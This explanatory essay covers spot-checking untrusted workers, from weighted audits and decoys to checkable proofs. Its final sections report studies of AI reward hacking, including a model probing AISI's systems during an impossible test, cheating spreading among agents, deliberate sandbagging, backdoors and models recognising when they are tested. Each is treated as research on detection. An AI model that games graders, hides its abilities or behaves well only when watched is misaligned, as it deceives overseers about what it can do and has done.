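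The gain is much larger when a few outputs matter far more than the rest. Suppose that 50 outputs are worth 1,000 each and 9,950 are worth 1 each, and that the supervisor can make 300 checks. If it spreads them evenly, it checks every output with probability 3%, and a saboteur who corrupts a valuable one can expect to do harm of 970. With the weighted rule,

50 × (1 − t/1,000) + 9,950 × (1 − t) = 300,

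which gives a t of about 0.975. The supervisor checks each valuable output with probability 99.9% and each ordinary one with probability 2.5%. The saboteur's best attack falls from 970 to about 1, with the same number of checks. The first 50 checks do nearly all of this. The other 250 only bring t down from 1 to 0.975.

This calculation assumes the saboteur corrupts only one output. Now suppose it can corrupt several, and the supervisor discards all its work after finding a bad one. Against evenly spread checks, the saboteur does the most expected harm, about 12,000, by corrupting about 33 valuable outputs. Against the weighted checks, the most it can expect to do is about 14, by corrupting about 39 ordinary outputs.

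Repeated attacks can complicate the rule further. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) studies attacks that remove the target when they succeed. It finds that more protection can sometimes make a target more attractive, because the target can survive for later attacks.

### Sampling by monetary value

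Financial auditors use a related method called monetary-unit sampling, which samples the dollars in the accounts instead of the invoices. A $100 invoice is 100 times as likely to be picked as a $1 invoice because it contains more dollars. Auditors usually check all the very large items and sample the rest. With 300 checks on the 10,000 outputs above, they would check all 50 valuable ones and 2.5% of the others, almost exactly the same as under the weighted rule.

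The methods differ more when the values are closer together. For the outputs worth 10, 5 and 2, checking in proportion to value gives probabilities of 59%, 29% and 12%. A saboteur who corrupts the output worth 10 then does expected harm of 4.1 instead of 3.33.

But proportional checking suits harm that adds up across items. A financial auditor is usually looking for errors that add up to a seriously misleading total, M. Suppose the auditor lets each item, with value v_i, escape a check with probability β^(v_i/M). For any set of false items whose values add up to M, these probabilities multiply to β, so the chance that all of them escape is the same whether the fraud consists of a few large items or many small ones. When each item is small compared with M, its chance of a check is almost proportional to its value.

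The IAEA manual uses the same rule, since a diverter also has to accumulate a total. At the fuel plant, inspectors check about one in 26 of the 20 kg containers and one in 100 of the 5 kg containers. The manual also derives a plan from game theory, in which the diverter picks the containers least likely to expose the diversion and the inspectors choose their samples to counter this. The plan's sample sizes are almost the same as the rule's.

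### When the worker knows more about the values

The weighted rule depends on how accurately the supervisor estimates the outputs' value. Suppose one of the outputs labelled ordinary is really worth 1,000, and the saboteur knows it. The supervisor checks that output only about 2.5% of the time, so the saboteur can expect to do about 975 in harm. This is slightly more than the 970 expected with evenly spread checks, because the supervisor has moved some checks away from the ordinary outputs. To reduce the expected harm to 100, the supervisor would have to check 90% of the ordinary outputs, or nearly 9,000 of them.

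Mistakes in the labels do much less damage if the worker can't spot them either. Suppose ten of the 9,950 ordinary outputs are really worth 1,000, but nobody knows which. An ordinary output is then worth about 2 on average, so a saboteur who picks one at random can expect to do about 2 in harm. A saboteur who can identify even one of the ten can still expect to do 975. The supervisor can reduce the advantage of knowing which outputs matter by learning more about the job or by hiding that information from the worker.

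In many jobs the worker is the first to find out which outputs matter. A laboratory, for example, doesn't know which molecule fits the protein until the worker has run the calculations. It might re-check the molecules with the best reported scores, since those are the ones it will spend money on. That will catch a worker who reports a good score for a useless molecule. But a worker who wants to hide a good molecule reports a poor score for it, which puts it in the group the laboratory rarely checks.

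Monetary-unit sampling has the same weakness. If a company records a $1,000 debt as $1, the entry is only as likely to be selected as any other $1 item, and a debt the company leaves out can't be selected at all. The supervisor is safer using estimates of value that the worker can't influence. A laboratory could label molecules by estimated value before handing them over, perhaps based on how closely they resemble known drugs, although this would miss a good molecule that doesn't resemble any of them.

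### Checking before the harm is done

The derivation also assumes that a check prevents the harm, which is true only if the check finishes before the supervisor acts on the output. Suppose the supervisor checks 99.9% of the valuable outputs, but has a 50% chance of acting on an output before its check is finished. A saboteur who corrupts one of them can then expect to do harm of about 500, and checking more outputs would hardly reduce it.

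The IAEA times its inspections by how long someone who diverted nuclear material would need to turn it into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors have to look.

Election officials can complete an audit before the result becomes final. Colorado announced on 19 November 2026 that its midterm audit had found no discrepancies, and county boards had until 25 November to certify their tallies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

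A supervisor can likewise hold outputs back until it has checked them. This needn't delay the whole job if only a few outputs can do serious harm. In the example above, the supervisor could use the 9,950 ordinary outputs at once and hold back only the 50 valuable ones.

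## Taking away the saboteur's choice of target

Weighted checks protect a supervisor who knows which outputs matter. If the worker learns this first, it can still falsify the one output that matters and do everything else honestly. The supervisor can instead redesign the job so that a single well-chosen error is no longer worth making.

### Decoys that look like the prize

Du and Goodrich, who described the hoarder, also proposed a defence they call chaff injection, after the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. The supervisor plants worthless items in the search that look like valuable finds. A worker who finds something then can't tell whether it is the prize or a fake that the supervisor already knows about.

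Suppose a job has 1,000,000 subproblems, one of which hides something valuable, and the supervisor makes 1% of them decoys. The workers will make about 10,000 finds, only one of which is real. A hoarder that withholds a find has about one chance in 10,000 of keeping the real one. Otherwise it has kept a decoy, and the supervisor notices it is missing.

A decoy is a kind of ringer, but it has to pass for the prize even when the worker looks closely.

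If it does, fines become useful again. Suppose the prize is worth $1 million to the hoarder. With a 3% check rate and no decoys, the fine must exceed $32 million to make hoarding unprofitable. With 10,000 decoys, a fine of about $100 is enough, because the hoarder has to risk it roughly 10,000 times for each real prize it keeps.

The decoys give the workers only about 1% more items to process, but making them can take the supervisor a lot of work. If a convincing decoy takes 100 times as long to make as a subproblem takes to solve, making 10,000 of them takes as much time as the whole job. The supervisor could then make just 100 decoys, and a hoarder would still have only about a 1% chance of keeping the prize.

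Some decoys are easy to make. When workers search for radio signals, for example, the supervisor can add an artificial signal to a recording. But in a search for record-breaking primes, a decoy would need to be an enormous unpublished prime, so the supervisor would have to do the workers' job to get one.

Even a good decoy fails if the worker can test its finds quickly, for example by trying each key on another message. Molecules are much harder to test, because each test is a laboratory experiment and a thief might have to make and test thousands. This difficulty also hinders a worker who reports every find honestly but keeps a copy.

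Decoys don't help against a saboteur who chose its target before the job began. A company that wants to hide one specific compound of a rival's can recognise that compound by its structure and doesn't care whether the other good scores are real. A saboteur without such a target could still withhold every find, but then thousands of decoys would go missing and the supervisor would know to run the search again.

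### Disguised questions

For some calculations, the supervisor can hide the question as well as the value of the answer. In a method called random self-reduction, it asks random-looking questions and works out the answer it wants from the replies. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used this method in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993) to get correct answers from faulty programs.

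The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). To learn f(x), the supervisor picks a random r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

For example, suppose f multiplies by 7 on the numbers from 0 to 99, with the count wrapping round to 0 after 99. The supervisor wants f(23) and draws r = 58 at random. It asks for f(81), which is 67, and f(58), which is 6. The difference is 61, which matches f(23), since 7 × 23 is 161, or 61 after wrapping round. Because r is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so is 23 + r, and neither question on its own reveals anything about the 23.

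Suppose the worker's program is wrong on a share ε of all inputs. Each of the two questions has probability ε of using a bad input, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This bound holds for every x, including the one a saboteur targets. If the program is wrong only at 23, a supervisor who asks for f(23) directly always gets a wrong answer. With the disguise, the supervisor gets a wrong answer only if r is 0 or 23, a 2% chance. With a million possible inputs instead of 100, the chance is two in a million.

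The supervisor can reduce the error further by repeating the procedure with a fresh r each time and taking the most common result. If 1% of inputs are bad, one round goes wrong up to 2% of the time, but the majority of five rounds goes wrong only about once in 13,000 times. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives an example in which a fifth of the inputs are bad and a round can fail 40% of the time. Taking the majority still works, but reducing the risk of error to one in 1,000 takes more than 200 rounds. Once a quarter of the inputs are bad, the bound no longer guarantees that most rounds will be right.

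The supervisor needs some assurance that the program is right on most inputs, which random spot-checks can provide. Spot-checks can't show whether the program is right on the one important input, but the disguise removes that worry by turning every question into a random one.

Blum and colleagues also found a way to test the program without knowing any right answers. The tester picks two random inputs and checks whether the program's answers to them add up to its answer for their sum. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, so Warmbrand describes a second one, which checks that the answer changes by the right amount when the input goes up by one.

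The disguise requires at least two questions for every one the supervisor wants answered, and often many more. To multiply two numbers modulo a third, the supervisor has to split both, which takes four questions per round. With up to one answer in 16 wrong, the procedure in Warmbrand's guide uses 166 rounds, or 664 questions, to cut the risk of error to one in a million. It would need far fewer with a more reliable worker.

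The work must also have the right algebraic structure. Modular arithmetic and the multiplication of whole numbers, polynomials and matrices over a finite field all qualify. A polynomial function of degree d takes d + 1 questions. A docking calculation doesn't qualify, because adding a random molecule to another molecule and subtracting the energies doesn't give a meaningful result.

#### A worker that remembers

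The error bound assumes that the worker's program is fixed, so its answer to one question never depends on the others. A worker that remembers earlier questions can break this assumption. In the toy example, three rounds might produce the pairs 81 and 58, 14 and 91, and 50 and 27. Each pair differs by 23, allowing for the wrap-around. A worker that notices this knows the supervisor's real question and can add 5 to the first answer in every pair. Each round then gives 66 instead of 61, and the wrong answer wins the majority vote.

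Blum and colleagues wrote about such programs separately in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989). One remedy is to send x + r to one worker and r to another. As long as the workers don't share their numbers, each sees only random numbers and can't aim an error at 23. If they collude, they can find x by subtracting r from x + r.

A trained machine-learning model is closer to a fixed program if its parameters don't change and it handles each query separately. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) applies the idea to models that are accurate on average but may contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that affects specific inputs. The method replaces the input with random ones and combines the answers, without trying to find the backdoor or check whether one exists. The paper shows that this works for a variety of machine-learning tasks, but these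 tasks too need structure that lets the supervisor recover the answer.

### Spreading a file so that small losses do no harm

File storage shows what happens when the supervisor changes how much damage a saboteur has to do. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way for a client to spot-check a file without downloading it. The client attaches a short tag to each block before uploading the file. The server later combines the sampled blocks and their tags into one proof of slightly more than a kilobit.

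The proof uses very few resources, but like any small random sample, it easily detects a 1% loss and almost never detects the loss of a single block. Shacham and Waters argue in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* that a guarantee covering, for example, 90% of the blocks is unsatisfactory for most practical purposes. They ask how happy a user would be to lose 10% of a file of accounting data. In a compressed file, losing only the compression tables would make the rest useless.

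A proof of retrievability is meant to show that the client can get the whole file back. The client first applies an error-correcting code. For example, a code might expand a file of 1,000 blocks to 2,000, any 1,000 of which are enough to recover the file. A saboteur then has to destroy at least 1,001 blocks to make the file unrecoverable, so each random check has a better than even chance of hitting a missing block. The probability that ten checks all miss is below 1/2^10, so ten checks catch the saboteur more than 99.9% of the time.

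Without the code, ten checks on the original 1,000 blocks would find a single lost block 1% of the time. That chance shrinks as the file grows, but ten checks are enough for a coded file of a billion blocks. Shacham and Waters suggest 22 checks for applications that can accept a one-in-a-million chance of error.

A client that doesn't want to double its storage can choose a weaker code and check more blocks. The table assumes one code for the entire file and an attacker who destroys just enough to make the file unrecoverable.

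| Share of blocks the code can lose | Extra storage | Checks for a 99.9% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 688 |
| 10% | 11% | 66 |
| 33% | 50% | 18 |
| 50% | 100% | 10 |

Codes that cover a whole large file tend to be slow, so practical systems cut the file into chunks and encode each one separately. The saboteur could then concentrate the damage on a single chunk. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) prevents this by encrypting the blocks and shuffling them into a secret order. It also hides check blocks with random contents, called sentinels, among the rest. To test the server, the client names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values.

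Sentinels resemble ringers, as Juels and Kaliski point out, but here the encryption makes them look like any other block. A server that destroys a large share of the file will destroy about the same share of the sentinels. If it destroys only a few blocks, it will probably miss the sentinels, but the error-correcting code repairs the file.

The worked example is a 2-gigabyte file of about 134 million blocks. The code turns every 223 blocks into a group of 255 and can repair up to 16 bad ones in each group. With a million sentinels added, the stored file is about 15% larger than the original. A server that corrupts 0.5% of the stored file, or about 770,000 blocks, has less than one chance in 200,000 of making the file unrecoverable.

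In each test, the client requests 1,000 sentinels and detects corruption on this scale at least 71% of the time. The simple sampling formula gives 99%, but the lower figure allows for a server that returns a damaged block correctly up to three-quarters of the time. Twelve tests bring the chance of missing the corruption below one in a million. The client can use each sentinel only once, so the supply lasts for 1,000 tests, or one a day for almost three years.

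The shuffling has to stay secret, but ordinary use can give it away. Ateniese and colleagues object that a client who reads the original file in sequence shows the server how the blocks fit together, and the server could then attack a single chunk. They prefer to leave the original data in place and encrypt and shuffle only the extra blocks that the code adds.

A server can pass even a perfect test and then refuse to hand over the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge.

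### The same idea for a calculation

A client can encode a file before sending it to a server, but it can't encode the outputs of an outsourced calculation in advance because they don't exist until the worker computes them. If the laboratory asks the worker to encode the energies it computes, the worker can falsify one before encoding the list, and the code will protect the false value as well as the true ones.

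Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by encoding the record of the whole calculation. The record lists the state of the computer after every step, and simple rules determine how each state follows from the one before. If the claimed output is false, any record that starts from the right input and ends with that output must break a rule somewhere, but it may do so in only one place. A supervisor who checked one random step out of a million would almost certainly miss the error.

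The encoding uses polynomials to spread this single fault over much of the proof. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree in only a few places. For instance, four numbers determine a curve of degree at most three. Using only the numbers 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 100, the worker can write down the curve's value at all 101 positions. Two different curves of this kind agree in at most three positions, so changing one of the four original numbers changes at least 98 of the 101 values. Checking one value at random then catches the change at least 97% of the time.

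The supervisor has no correct record to compare with, so it checks whether the worker's record follows the rules for each step. In outline, the worker encodes its record as a polynomial, and the rules for all the steps become an equation between polynomials. If the record breaks even one rule, the two sides of the equation differ in most places, so the supervisor only has to compare them at a few random points.

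It also has to confirm that the worker's list comes from a low-degree polynomial, or nearly does. It does this with random consistency tests, much like the ones Blum and colleagues devised for linear functions. Finally, it checks that the record begins with the right input and ends with the claimed output.

If a false claim fails each round of tests with a probability of at least 1/2, ten rounds catch it 99.9% of the time, the same figure as for the file that survives the loss of half its blocks. This holds whether the worker faked the entire calculation or altered one step in a billion.

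As with sampled outputs, the worker must commit to the proof before it learns where the supervisor will look, for example by sending the root of a Merkle tree. Later systems, known as SNARGs and SNARKs, compress the exchange into one short message. Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann (2025), in *Supervised Distributed Computing*, explain that these are strictly speaking "arguments" and not proofs, because a false one only has to be infeasible to compute, rather than impossible to produce as a false proof normally is.

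Such a proof can also show that a search found nothing. "Test these billion keys and list the matches" is a program, and a hoarder who has found a match can't prove that the program's output was an empty list. The hoarder can still report the key and also use it.

The worker has to do far more computing to produce the proof than the job itself requires. The supervisor also has to specify the program and its input exactly. The proof shows only that the worker ran that program correctly. If the docking program is a poor model of how molecules behave, the result is useless even though the proof is valid.

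### Answers that carry their own evidence

Sampling is unnecessary when every output can be tested quickly. A worker can make its answer easy to verify by returning extra information with it, called a certificate. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest possible flow through a network.

Suppose the network carries water from a reservoir to a town, and the worker reports a maximum flow of 10 units. Its certificate is a set of pipes with a total capacity of 10 whose removal would cut off the town. All the water has to pass through those pipes, so no flow can exceed 10. The supervisor only has to confirm that the reported flow fits the network's pipes and add up the capacities of the pipes in the set. To report a maximum of 9, a saboteur would need a set with a total capacity of 9 whose removal would cut off the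 town, and no such set exists.

The supervisor can test some other answers directly, without a certificate. For example, Freivalds' method checks whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The supervisor picks a random column vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ for at least half the possible choices of r.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the standard way takes a billion multiplications, and one round of this test takes about three million. With the same three million, a supervisor could recompute 3,000 of the million entries in C. If the worker has falsified a single entry, that sample has a 0.3% chance of including it, while one round of Freivalds' test detects the error half the time. Twenty rounds take 6% as many multiplications as the original calculation and miss the false entry once in a million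 tries.

#### Letting the workers do the checking

Even quick tests add up for the supervisor when a job has millions of tasks, and the supervisor also has to receive all the data. Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann have the workers do the testing instead. The supervisor knows only which tasks depend on which others, and assigns them to randomly chosen workers. Each worker tests the outputs of earlier tasks before using them. If a worker rejects an output, the supervisor gives the task that produced it to another worker.

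When the tasks form a simple chain, a bad worker can set the job back by only about one step. The supervisor picks a new worker for each task partly to prevent a form of targeted sabotage. If one worker did the whole chain, it could behave honestly until the last task and then force the supervisor to start over.

This method needs most of the workers to be honest. For a chain, the guarantee holds only if at most one worker in 12 is adversarial, and the limit is stricter when each task depends on several others. The 2026 paper's method works with any fixed share of adversarial workers below 100%. An honest worker that can test an output itself doesn't need a majority vote, which would be useless if most workers lied.

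In the newer method, the supervisor assigns several workers to each task, one after another. A new worker first asks some of the task's earlier workers for their output and tests what they send. If it finds a correct output, it passes it on without redoing the calculation. Otherwise, it collects the inputs from workers on the preceding tasks, tests them, and does the calculation itself.

If 90% of the workers are adversarial, a task needs 132 workers in turn before the chance that all of them are adversarial falls below one in a million. But honest workers carry out each task only slightly more than once on average, because later ones reuse the first correct output they find. This is a large improvement on duplicating every task.

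All of this depends on having the quick test. Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues assume one exists and concentrate on scheduling. The 2025 paper supplies tests for matrix multiplication and sorting, but says it isn't yet clear how far the approach extends to other problems. Both papers also assume that the supervisor, the source of the data and the recipient of the results are reliable.

#### Work without a certificate

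It is usually easier to verify that a worker found something than that there was nothing to find. A supervisor can check a reported key by trying it, but a worker who reports that none of its billion keys fits has no comparably easy way to prove it. Similarly, anyone can measure a short route through a list of cities, but there is no known quick way to confirm in general that no shorter route exists. Network flows are unusual in having simple evidence both that a flow of a given size is possible and that no larger one is.

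Hoarders and many saboteurs report false negatives, which are harder to check than false positives. The laboratory can check a good docking score by recalculating one energy at the position the worker reports. A poor score means that the molecule fits badly in every position, so the laboratory would have to repeat the search to confirm it.

Long simulations generally have no special certificate either. The supervisor can repeat them or use a general-purpose proof of the whole calculation, which takes extra computation. Such a proof isn't possible for work without an exact definition of a correct answer, such as deciding whether a report leaves out something important.

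| Repair | What the supervisor must know | Main cost | Work it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | How to make fakes that pass for the prize | Making and processing the fakes | Searches for rare finds that are hard to test in secret |
| Disguised questions | A rule for recovering the wanted answer from random ones | Two or more questions for each answer, from workers who can't link them | Linear functions, polynomials, modular and matrix arithmetic |
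| Error-correcting codes | The data, before handing them over | Extra storage, about 15% to 100% in the main examples | Stored files |
| Probabilistically checkable proofs | The exact program and input | Much more computing for the worker | Calculations with a complete specification |
| Certificates and direct tests | A quick test of whether an answer is right | One test per output, and sometimes extra output from the worker | Network flows, matrix products, sorting, factoring |

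Nearly all of these methods are hard to apply to the drug screen. The energies it computes have no convenient algebraic structure, and only the good scores are easy to confirm. Decoys would deter a worker from hiding good molecules it happens to find, but not from hiding a specific one it already has in mind. To guard against that saboteur, the laboratory can pay for proofs of all the calculations or give every molecule to a second, unrelated worker.

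## Judging spot-checks of an AI that holds back effort

Any machine that runs the docking program can produce the right energies, so if a worker returns a wrong one, either the machine failed or the worker cheated. A wrong answer from an AI is harder to interpret. Supervisors often give an AI questions to find out what it can do, and it may get one wrong simply because it doesn't know the answer.

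Three behaviours are called underperformance. In reward hacking, a system gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. In sandbagging, it deliberately does worse than it could, usually on a test of its abilities. Sandbagging can be broad, affecting the whole test, or selective, affecting only certain capabilities.

| Behaviour | What the system would gain | Where the bad outputs are | What a random check reveals |
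|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A pass without a proper solution | Mostly where an honest pass is hard to get | Cheating, if the checker looks beyond the score |
| Broad sandbagging | A low overall score | All over the test | Weakness, which may or may not be real |
| Selective sandbagging | A low score on one capability | Within that capability | Nothing unusual, unless it covers that capability |

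A system has something to gain in this sense if its training or instructions push it towards that result, even if it doesn't want anything as a person does.

### Cheating to pass

A reward hacker is much like a lazy cheater, since it wants to pass and doesn't care which outputs are wrong. But it has little reason to cheat on a task it can easily do, whereas a lazy cheater saves effort on any task it skips. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programming tasks are hard enough to tempt the system, and it cheats on 17 of them. A random check of 60 tasks finds at least one cheat about 65% of the time. A supervisor who could pick out the 50 hard tasks would find all 17 cheats by checking only those 50.

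The supervisor also has to check more than the score. A reward hack passes the grader by definition, so running the same grader again will never expose it. Hidden tests or a careful reading of the work can, though readers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's models, peralice (2026) at first thought a grader's reports of cheating were errors because the model described its solutions so convincingly. The descriptions turned out to misstate numbers in the code.

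An ordinary ringer exposes workers who get it wrong. A task that can't be passed honestly also makes a good trap, because any worker who appears to pass it must have cheated. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once set this kind of trap by accident, when a setup mistake made one of its hacking tests impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

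### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used impossible tasks to study whether AI agents (systems that carry out work with little human direction) pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated, because an honest agent could only fail it or report the fault.

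The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and four-fifths of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

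Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped less than a supervisor might expect. In one experiment, another AI reviewed each submission and accepted only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 (34%) went on to cheat. It is hard to tell how many would have cheated anyway, because the rate among agents with an empty record ranged from zero to 44% across the experiments.

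In another experiment, agents saw a record that labelled a cheat as accepted, then said an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the agent responsible. Of these agents, 68% still cheated, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. One explanation Vaid offers is that the record showed agents how to cheat, since every correct program failed the faulty test and the recorded cheat gave them code that passed.

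Supervisors who rely on blacklisting can ban a cheater and redo its jobs. This removes the cheater's own errors, but other workers may already have read its code and copied the cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Finding one cheater helps the supervisor decide where to check next. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At those rates, checking three agents next to a known cheater finds another cheater about 82% of the time, while checking three agents with no cheating neighbour finds one about 6% of the time.

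The habit isn't universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

### Failing on purpose

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging in AI as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". Recent papers on the subject usually cite van der Weij and colleagues' 2024 study of sandbagging in language models.

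A model can gain from holding back effort on tests because of how developers use the results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that many safety plans take effect only when a model shows a dangerous capability. A model that hides the capability may therefore go into use with fewer safeguards than it needs. A dishonest developer could also gain by training a model to fail the tests.

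It isn't clear how often models hold back effort unprompted. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of an AISI report by the law firm CMS, states that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of spontaneous attempts. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* cites a 2024 study in which some models strategically underperformed without being prompted to. Taylor and colleagues describe the scenarios in that line of work as crafted for the purpose, which may explain the disagreement.

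Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any system that scores at least 60 on a test of 100 questions, and a particular system could score 80. To stay below 60, it has to deliberately miss at least 21 questions it could have answered. Sampling works well because this smallest harmful number is fairly high. A random ten questions will include at least one of the 21 about 92% of the time. But the system would have got 20 other questions wrong anyway, and the supervisor can't tell these from the 21 it missed on purpose.

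Selective sandbagging is harder to notice. Suppose a general test has 50 questions on each of 20 subjects, and a system that can answer 80% of them correctly in every subject holds itself to 30% in one. Its overall score falls from 80% to 77.5%. If the supervisor marks a random 100 questions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a drop this small can't be distinguished from chance variation. Only about five of those questions will cover the sandbagged subject.

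Marking all 50 questions on that subject would make the weakness obvious but wouldn't reveal its cause, because honest systems can also be much worse at one subject than another.

### When the worker wants to fail

Ringers and spot-checks work on a lazy cheater because it has to pass them to get away with cheating. A sandbagging system succeeds by failing the capability test, so every planted question it gets wrong helps it. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't solve this, since it would also punish an honest system that couldn't answer correctly.

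In a key search, a worker that misses a ringer must have skipped part of the search, because any worker can encrypt a message with a key. But when an AI system gets a planted chemistry question wrong, the supervisor can see the error without being able to tell whether the system could have answered correctly.

Asking more questions doesn't help a supervisor tell a sandbagging system from a weak one if both would produce the same scores. If the supervisor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is sandbagging, the chance is still 10% after 100 questions or 10,000. To learn more, the supervisor needs independent evidence of what the system can do.

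Sometimes the score alone is evidence that an AI is deliberately underperforming. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, guessing gets about 25 right and gets ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tries. A system that scores ten very probably knows many of the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows this test from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to judge whether a patient's symptoms are genuine. But in that study, small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them gave option E or F 58% of the time. That pattern is suspicious too, though the paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated model might not show it.

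A model's written reasoning may also show that it intends to underperform, but the model may still perform well. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some models wrote that they would sandbag on programming tasks and then produced correct code.

### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could tell sandbagging from real weakness. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of these two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved it had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag. To mislead the investigators, the red team could train odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, into any of the five models.

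A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing the passwords. It spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring their internal activity. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models, and this exposed the sandbagger it had missed. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. One example can't teach a model much, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, and the blue team still judged only two of the five models correctly, the same number it would have got right by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

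Training a model on examples from tests where it wasn't sandbagging did not restore its performance on the tests where it was. To uncover selective sandbagging this way, a supervisor has to first suspect the right capability and then train the model on examples from tests of it.

Sandbagging turned out to be easier to remove than to prove, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test. This makes sense for a supervisor who mainly wants to know what a system can do, because if the score rises after training, the higher score is the better estimate of the system's ability, whatever caused the lower one.

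The games had only one blue team and ten models, counting those in an easier trial round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore to full performance than ones that underperform because of goals they developed in training.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tried the more direct approach of asking a group of known sandbagging models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, and put the same questions to ordinary models for comparison. Among the ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team in the auditing games had built its sandbaggers, falsely confessed on three questions. A smaller Llama model falsely confessed on six, and three models from other families on none. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless the supervisor knows how often honest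 models of the same family confess.

### Recognising a test

Ringers work only if the worker can't tell them from real items. AI researchers study the same problem under the name evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A system that recognises a test could hide a capability during the test and use it elsewhere, or behave well only during the test.

AISI found that in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December study. This doesn't show that the model could recognise tests, because it might have wondered just as often during real tasks. To judge whether test items look real, the supervisor has to compare the model's suspicions during tests and real tasks.

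In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies scored higher than its predecessors.

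Suppose a model suspects it is being tested on 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks, which is about as accurate as the best of these, and the supervisor hides 100 tests among 9,900 real tasks. If the model misbehaved only when it didn't suspect a test, it would misbehave on 7,940 items, 20 of them tests. The check rate on its misbehaviour would fall from 1% to about 0.25%. This is a serious loss, but the hidden tests would still have some value, and the model would also behave well on the 1,980 real tasks it wrongly suspected.

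Counting how often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked them afterwards, the older Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted in 11% of runs, compared with 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

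Figures for how often models recognize a test also depend heavily on the test and the measure, so a single percentage would hide these differences. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Singapore laboratory gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning, whichever version of the task they received.

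### Suspecting a test and acting on it

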